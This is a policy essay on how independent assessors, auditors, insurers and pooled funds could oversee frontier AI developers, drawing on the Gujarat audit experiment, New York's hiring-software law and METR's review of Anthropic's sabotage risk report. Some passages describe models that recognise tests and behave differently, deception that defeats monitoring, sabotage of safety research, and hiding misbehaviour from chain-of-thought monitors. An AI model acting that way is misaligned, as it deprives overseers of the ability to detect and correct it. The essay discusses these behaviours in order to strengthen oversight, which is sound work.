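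Supporters often compare IVOs with the checks in other industries. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites those on aircraft, medicines and company accounts, and points out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. The 737 MAX weakens this example, because the FAA delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner piece by a Fathom author, describes an IVO's work as a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. Testing the product this way would work well for some dangers, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, but would miss others, like a company's failure to protect its model weights from theft.

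### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one part of it and still misjudge its overall risk. They call these mistakes "abstraction errors". For example, an auditor might approve a public chatbot while the company uses a more dangerous model internally. The company might also relax a filter the week after the audit, connect an otherwise safe model to tools that let it do harm, or protect its public service but leave its model weights exposed.

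The proposal has eight design principles. One is that audits should look at the whole company. Another is that they should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Auditors should have deep but secure access, be independent and expert, use rigorous, reproducible methods, and report clearly. They should also keep monitoring, because a developer can change its system at any time. An audit's conclusions should lapse once the facts behind them change.

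The remaining principle is that every audit should state which of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it reaches. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of several model versions, the models' written reasoning, some internal documents, a few interviews | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
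| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, full safety documents, interviews across departments | Undisclosed models or training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data, staff and decisions, with constant automated monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
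| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on computer hardware, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The largest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, where the auditor takes less on trust. It repeats some of the company's tests, compares written policies with records of actual decisions, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Even $1 million is a small sum for those companies, so the shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

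Few private auditors have expertise in every subject, so a lead auditor would bring in specialists, for instance in biology or computer security, and take responsibility for the whole audit. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion.

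A separate body would oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise corporate auditors after the Enron scandal. The AI version would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than a government agency. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Government would give final approval to its standards. To make capture harder, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove them.

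These auditors would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, who could impose requirements and fines. The proposal also leaves open how safe a company has to be. Auditors would compare a company with its own policies, existing law and good industry practice, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. A company with a weak policy could follow it and get a good report. Hadfield and Clark's proposal addresses this problem better, at least in principle, because elected governments would first set the required outcomes.

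### Why use many assessors?

The simplest argument for licensing many assessors is specialisation. Testing whether a model can help make a virus takes different skills from testing whether it deceives its users, and no existing organisation is excellent at everything. Assessors with different methods may also notice different problems.

Private organisations can usually hire people and change their tests faster than a public agency. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the US government lacked the talent to oversee frontier developers itself, while outside assessors had shown they were at the forefront of their field. He added that several parts of the government were competing to control AI policy. Expertise built up inside one department could be wasted if another won, whereas an outside assessor could work for whichever department won.

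Having several assessors also makes capture harder, since a developer would need to win over more than one. Hadfield and Clark hope that rival assessors would expose one that cheated to win customers. Leicht shares Brundage and colleagues' concern about concentrating oversight in one institution. He thinks outsiders need to work inside AI companies, but would rather they not be government officials, because that would resemble the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms.

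These arguments assume that the assessors differ from one another. In September 2026, Leicht thought METR was the closest to being able to both investigate incidents and oversee a company, and that Apollo Research was making progress towards that. He wanted more organisations quickly because he thought it unreasonable to rely on a single organisation never making a mistake. But new assessors will recruit from the same small field, and may use the same tests and worry about the same dangers.

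As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has one serious danger and five assessors examine it, each with a 30% chance of finding the danger. If their chances are independent and they publish every finding, the probability that at least one of them finds the danger is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

If the five assessors share a blind spot that contains half of all dangers, and each still finds 30% of the rest, the probability that at least one of them finds a given danger falls to 42%. Adding more assessors with the same blind spot can never raise it above 50%. Part of the fall occurs because each assessor now finds fewer dangers. But even if each still found 30% of all dangers, the five together would find only 49%.

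A shared blind spot of this kind is quite plausible. For example, a model that recognised tests and changed its behaviour could fool all five assessors at once. A sixth assessor with an unusual method would then be more useful than five more with the usual one. Licensing bodies should therefore be wary of requiring every assessor to use the same tests, even though common tests make results easier to compare.

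### How to combine their verdicts

The effect of having five assessors also depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose again that each has an independent 30% chance of noticing that a system is unsafe, and also a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one by mistake.

| Rule | Chance of stopping an unsafe system | Chance of stopping a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 30% | 10% |
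| The developer needs one pass and may try all five | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Any of the five can block | 83% | 41% |
| Two of the five must object | 47% | 8% |
| Three of the five must object | 16% | 1% |

The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of assessors. If the developer needs only one pass from five assessors, an unsafe system gets through with probability 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. A single assessor would let it through 70% of the time, so adding the other four makes the public less safe. If any assessor can block, the system catches most dangers but also stops 41% of safe models, which developers would not tolerate for long. A majority vote catches fewer dangers than a single assessor, because most assessors will usually miss a danger that is hard to find. Requiring two objections catches more dangers than a single assessor and stops fewer safe models.

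Counting votes is a crude way to use the evidence, though. An assessor who has made a model do something dangerous can show the others how, so they can check the finding without having to discover it themselves. Such checks would rule out most false alarms and confirm most real dangers. A sensible rule might be for every assessor to report all its findings to a regulator, who would have serious ones reproduced before acting. Judgements, such as whether a company's managers take safety seriously, would be harder to check this way.

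Under the table's second rule, the developer engages in assessor shopping. A real developer would not need to try all five assessors, because it would soon learn which was the most lenient and go there first. The other four would then have a reason to relax their own standards. Hadfield and Clark's proposal has to allow some freedom to switch, since the threat of losing customers pushes private regulators to improve, but a developer can use the same freedom to escape a strict assessor.

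Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections against this. They say that payment should never depend on the verdict, and that no client should provide a large share of an auditor's income. Ordinary auditors often see a risk to their independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but the paper concedes that frontier AI may have too few customers for such a low limit. It also proposes standard contract terms, so that developers cannot look for an auditor willing to accept less access. Regulators could go further by requiring developers to disclose every assessor they approached and publish every verdict, including those from engagements that ended early. Developers could still look for a lenient assessor, but the other assessors' objections would be public.

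### A model of how to pay private regulators

Even an honest private regulator may do careless work if it is cheaper. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how government could pay regulators to invest in good tests.

Bova and colleagues' model has 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators. The companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60% risk of causing a disaster. Society would be better off if every company did the safety work, but competition pushes them to skip it. The range of cases where this happens is called the "dilemma zone".

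Each regulator chooses to be strict or lax. Being strict costs one unit of money and gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, which it then slows to half the speed of a careful company. A lax regulator spends nothing and catches no unsafe companies. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave, so some will be careful only if their regulator is strict. Over time, companies and regulators copy their most successful peers and occasionally try a strategy at random.

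Bova and colleagues compare two ways for government to pay the regulators 1.2 units per company. Under a "bounty", a regulator gets the money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it gets the money unless it fails to notice that one of its companies was unsafe.

Bounties fail in the model. Suppose companies are careful only when a strict regulator is watching. A strict regulator then spends one unit, catches nobody and loses money, while a lax one breaks even. In the long run no regulator invests in good tests, and companies behave as they would without regulation. With the vigilant payment, the strict regulator earns 1.2 and spends 1, for a profit of 0.2. The lax regulator loses its payment because it does not notice its companies misbehaving.

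The vigilant scheme also has flaws. If companies are always careful, a lax regulator keeps the full 1.2 while a strict one makes only 0.2. Some regulators then stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return. Bova and colleagues also warn that reputation can act as a hidden bounty. An assessor that wins future work mainly by catching companies out would have a reason to exaggerate its findings and little to gain from companies that behave well.

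They then compare the market with a government regulator that detects unsafe behaviour equally well. The government regulator stops all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, which the market does not. But it also slows companies down when the risk is low and society would prefer them to move quickly. Private regulators do less of this because they stop investing in tests when strictness is not rewarded. Once the harm from overregulation is counted, the market does better overall.

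That comparison depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The government regulator in the model is always strict, whereas a real one could relax when it learns that a risk is low. Bova and colleagues also find that overregulation matters much less when an AI disaster would do great harm to people outside the company. For these disasters, which are the ones that worry people most about frontier AI, the stricter government regulator looks more attractive than the overall result suggests.

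The model leaves out bribery and capture, and it also leaves out assessor shopping because companies do not pick their regulators. Its fifty companies are far more than the number at the frontier. Government can take back a payment only if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the private regulator missed, so it needs good monitoring of its own. Bova and colleagues accept this and describe regulatory markets as a complement to government regulation. Their warning about bounties is the most useful result because it rests on the simple argument that assessors who earn money only by catching companies will stop looking once companies learn to behave well under scrutiny.

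### Should developers hire their own referees?

In most of these schemes, developers choose and pay the organisations that judge them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), calls this a key design flaw. An IVO that wants more business has a financial reason to be lenient. The same problem arose in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors hired and paid by factories gave misleadingly favourable reports.

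The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. If developers must pay for the harm their AI causes and carry insurance against those claims, insurers have to assess each developer's risk. Riskier developers pay higher premiums, and a developer that nobody will insure cannot legally operate. An insurer that is too lenient loses its own money when claims arrive, whereas a lenient IVO may lose nothing unless the government notices and withdraws its licence.

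With insurance, government would also not need to specify every precaution. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on liability and insurance, argues that liability automatically grows with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who often know best which ones are worth the cost.

Defenders of licensed assessors propose several ways to keep them independent of developers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence. Brundage and colleagues want to find ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone else. Leicht argues that assessors are most vulnerable while developers can refuse to admit them, and that they could be more critical if government made assessment compulsory. He concedes that familiarity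 with the companies would still create blind spots, and suggests rotating assessors between them. However, compulsory assessment does little to protect a strict assessor if the developer can choose another.

Insurers may not be able to do the job the alternative gives them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their customers use, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security.

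Some insurers may prefer not to know about weaknesses in a customer's network. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an insurer that discovers one and does nothing can face legal claims itself. Customers also resist sharing internal data because the insurer might later use it to dispute a claim. The article concludes that AI insurance needs an independent organisation, in effect a third-party assessor, to measure the risks.

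Other insurers want to avoid the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the law would effectively ban frontier development, and legislators would face great pressure to weaken it.

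The worst risks are the hardest to insure. An insurer can lose no more than the money it has, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse. It might also undercharge for many years before a rare disaster revealed the mistake. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be more useful for everyday harms from AI products than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

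AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* offers a partial solution by proposing that developers be made to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, they can lose the money, which goes towards repairing the damage. This would bring in more capital than insurers have and give investors a reason to study each developer closely. It would not help with a catastrophe that no amount of money could repair.

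Insurance and licensed assessment can work together. For ordinary harms, the insurer could choose the assessor, since it loses money if the assessor is too lenient. For catastrophic risks, a public body could assign assessors and pay them from a levy on all developers. That would stop developers from shopping for lenient assessors, but it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to make private regulators improve. With so few frontier developers, that competition would be weak anyway, so the trade-off seems worthwhile.

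## Audit rules tested in Gujarat's factories and New York's hiring software

Economists have tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their own auditors, though for factory pollution rather than AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Auditors working under the new rules became much more honest, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. New York City later required independent audits of hiring software but let employers choose and pay the auditors. Most of the employers that researchers checked had published no audit.

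### How Gujarat's audits went wrong

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Its inspections did not seem to enforce pollution limits, so in 1996 the state's High Court introduced outside audits. Every year, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the board.

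The rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and limited each team to 15 factories a year. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certification for filing false readings, and a factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

Even so, the reports were unreliable, as the board, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues before the experiment began. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time, but the required measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not measuring everything they reported. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board was not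 following up on them, but lost.

### The experiment

The sample was all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that needed an audit from a private firm. Most of them made textiles. The researchers put 233 factories under new rules, chosen at random, and left 240 under the old ones for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
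2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

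Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the factories' actual pollution.

### What happened to the reports

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. Auditors had therefore falsely reported 28.8% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%, to about 5%.

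| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in the sample | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The readings for airborne particles show how auditors cheated. Under the old rules, they reported almost three-quarters of factories as just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), where a reading was legal but not so low that it looked suspicious. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were over the limit. The new rules reduced this kind of reporting but didn't end it.

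The improvement came from the same audit firms reporting more honestly when they had less to gain from lying, not from replacing dishonest auditors. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that those on factories under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit.

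Many factories filed no audit under the old system, and the new rules did not significantly change this. In any given year, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group did not file. This complicates the comparison between the groups, because the dirtiest factories may have been the most likely not to file. Adjusting for the kinds of factory that did not file reduces the estimated fall in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19.

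### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was small enough to have been due to chance.

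The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the factories that cleaned up were mostly those far above the limit, which faced the greatest risk of punishment. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

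The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the improvement in auditors' honesty, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine because those factories had a history of violations. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

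### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, backchecks and pay for accuracy, because every factory under the new rules got all four. The sample was too small to test them one at a time.

When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend and to factories under the old rules. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors were also more accurate at factories under the old rules when a college had recently rechecked one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

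Both clues concern checks on the auditor's accuracy. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of assigning auditors to factories or of paying them from a central pool, the two parts that AI policy proposals borrow most often.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the reform would work well alone. An auditor with higher pay but no supervision could pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Backchecks would achieve little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

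### Why frontier AI is harder

Random assignment works best with many companies and many auditors. The Gujarat sample had 42 audit firms in 2009. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, and only a few assessors can examine a developer in depth. If each audit were assigned at random to one of three assessors, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting the same assessor next time. Each assessor would know it would probably need the developer's cooperation again soon.

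Assessors also need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor must learn a lot about a client, as in financial auditing. Assignments of that length seem sensible for frontier AI, but they would give the assessor more time to grow close to the company.

A bigger difficulty is that AI assessors have no agreed measurement to repeat. An engineering college could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare its reading with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. But the result of an AI test depends on the instructions, tools and time that the tester gives the model. If a second tester gets a model to do something dangerous after the first tester failed to, the first report was wrong but may have been honest. If both testers fail, they may have made the same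 mistake.

This makes it risky to pay assessors for accuracy. Without a known correct answer, a funder would have to reward them for agreeing with one another. An assessor with an unusual method would then lose money when it found something the others had missed.

Backchecks could still catch fabrication and carelessness. A backchecker could rerun a test on the same saved version of a model, or confirm that the documents an assessor cites exist and support its conclusions. Backchecks would be much less useful for checking judgements, such as whether a developer has made a convincing case that its model is safe.

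The Gujarat board was also tougher than any AI regulator has been so far. In the year before the experiment, it had ordered utilities to disconnect about one in ten of the factories that later filed audits. An honest report about an AI model would not have the same effect on a developer that expected no penalty.

### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which took effect in New York City in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain software to select job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish the results, and tell candidates about the software. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the employer hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. However, the auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer or the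 result.

The auditor calculates "impact ratios" for sex, race and ethnicity. If the software advances 50% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.6. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not ban software that falls below this level or require employers to fix it. Its supporters hoped publicity would be enough, because job seekers could avoid biased employers and employers would look for fairer software.

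*Null Compliance* (2024) is the main study of whether employers published anything. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

| What researchers found | Employers (of 391) |
|---|---|
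| A published bias audit | 18 |
| A notice telling candidates about the software | 13 |
| Both | 11 |

Some of these employers had no vacancies in the city at the time, but the rate was hardly better among the 267 that did, 14 of which had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole job market. A later search suggests that audits were scarce more generally. Gerchick et al. (2025) tried to collect every audit publicly available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports.

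### How employers' discretion weakened the law

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two companies could use identical software, and only the one that described it as the most important factor would need an audit. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that an earlier draft would have covered most such software.

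Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers had no way to check, a situation they call "null compliance". An outsider who cannot find an audit cannot tell whether the employer does not use the kind of hiring software the law covers, has decided that its software is exempt, or is hiding a bad result.

An employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to pay for an audit, read it and keep it private. The fine for doing so is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers convert to a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case against the employer.

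Some employers seem to have done this. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The auditors also said that, in their experience, many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below the rule's 0.8 threshold. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers were suppressing bad results, since some may have stopped using biased software, but the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

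Even an auditor who wants to be thorough may not be able to examine much of the software, because most employers rent it from another company, and neither they nor their auditors normally get access to its training data or internal workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same product quite differently.

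The law may still have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers consider what their software does and whether they need it.

### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. Job seekers are badly placed to complain because they rarely know whether software played a part in their rejection, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, puts the total at two complaints in two years.

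In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

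The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It did not need wider investigative powers to read the public documents more carefully.

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit if employers took that advice.

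*Null Compliance* recommends several changes to the law, and the Gujarat experiment suggests where they would fall short. Covering all software that scores or ranks candidates would remove the easiest excuse for not having an audit, but employers would still choose the auditor. Collecting audits in one public place would make missing ones easier to notice, but it would not make the rest accurate. A minimum legal ratio would give the audits consequences, but it could tempt auditors to report results just above 0.8, as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the limit.

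Frontier AI laws have one advantage over Local Law 144 because everyone knows who the main developers are. But developers can still have discretion over whether a requirement applies to them, for example through the EU code's exemption for models that are as safe as an earlier one. Outsiders who see no evaluation will not know whether the exemption was justified unless a regulator closely examines the developer's argument.

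### Enron and its auditor

Audits can also fail in a well-established profession. Arthur Andersen was one of the five accounting firms that dominated the auditing of large American companies, and it had a valuable reputation to protect. But it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

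Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the oversight board that Brundage and colleagues would like to copy for AI. The board is a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act and later rules restricted what other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

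The reform gave accountancy something like Gujarat's backchecks, but without random assignment or central payment, so companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. An oversight board for AI could therefore punish bad work after finding it, but assessors would still have a financial reason to please developers.

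### Who pays AI assessors now

METR deals with this conflict by accepting no payment for its risk assessments. Until recently, that meant working with little money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Donors may spread commitments over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but METR can afford to turn down developers' money.

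Donations have other problems. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support a whole field of assessors. METR's success does not mean less prominent organisations could raise similar sums. Donors can also decide which risks deserve attention. An assessor that relies on donations from people worried about AI catastrophe may be very independent of developers but still have an incentive to keep its donors worried.

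METR still accepts free tokens and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that provide them. OpenAI also supplied credits for the unpaid inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Long tests of AI agents can use many tokens, so an assessor that lost these gifts might have to run fewer or shorter tests.

With more money, METR could buy more of its own tokens, but it still could not get access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Of the 22 risk assessments on METR's website, 19 were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. If American developers stopped cooperating, METR would keep its income but lose most of its current work.

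Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar point to CNBC. He was less concerned about whether an assessor had been paid for one report than about whether it would lose future business if the report was unfavourable.

Other assessors take money from investors, who eventually expect them to make a profit. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Vals may be able to earn money from businesses choosing which AI to use, but an assessor that specialises in catastrophic risks has few possible customers besides governments and AI developers.

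Developers sometimes pay evaluators directly. Anthropic is funding the work of evaluators from Accenture, a consultancy with commercial ties to AI companies. It justified this by the urgency of the work, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. This admission is useful because Anthropic would have more influence over assessors if it kept paying them.

No change in how an assessment organisation is funded fully resolves its staff's conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that staff who used to work for AI companies may still own shares in them that they cannot yet sell. The organisation could bar staff from assessing companies in which they own shares, but it might then have nobody qualified to do the assessment.

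### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for the leading companies, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. The contribution would grow automatically with that spending.

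The Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face penalties.

The fund would probably have enough money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the simplest kind of frontier audit costs at most $600,000, so a single $10 million contribution would pay for at least 16, if enough qualified auditors were available. Compared with the Gujarat reforms, however, the proposal has some gaps.

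| Part of the Gujarat package | In the proposed fund? | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | Yes, though not at random | A developer can still refuse to give the assessor access |
| A central pool pays | Yes | A large contributor could threaten to leave a voluntary fund |
| Somebody repeats a random sample of the work | No, though a second person should review decisions | A careless assessor may escape notice |
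| Pay depends on accuracy | No | Nobody has a reliable measure of accuracy for most AI assessments |

A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving, but it needs a law, and developers would lobby over the rate and who runs the fund. Paying assessors out of general taxation would make them less dependent on the industry, but politicians could cut the budget of an assessor whose findings embarrassed them.

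A small public body could do the missing backchecks. In Gujarat, colleges rechecked only a fifth of readings, but no auditor knew in advance which ones. The UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office could likewise repeat a random fifth of private assessors' tests, even if it lacked the staff to repeat them all. Either body would need access to the same version of each model and a full record of how the assessor tested it.

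## METR's reviews of AI companies' own risk claims

A company's claim that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is harder to check than a pollution reading, because nobody can measure the risk directly. The company argues for the claim in a risk report that combines test results, internal records and staff judgement, and an assessor has to decide whether the argument is sound. METR reviewed three such arguments from Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026. It then published its own assessment of four companies and, in June, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It needed the companies' consent for all this work.

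### The pilot review

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report in the summer of 2025 as practice for duties it might later take on under its safety framework, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means an AI system acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or hiding weaknesses in important code. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

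Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft internal review of it, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also reproduces a checklist of assumptions that METR asked the company to confirm. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that it had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. Developers monitor models partly by reading this written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down while continuing to misbehave.

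METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

Follow-up questions proved more useful. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic may not have looked closely enough until an outsider asked. However, METR had no way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had increased from older models to newer ones.

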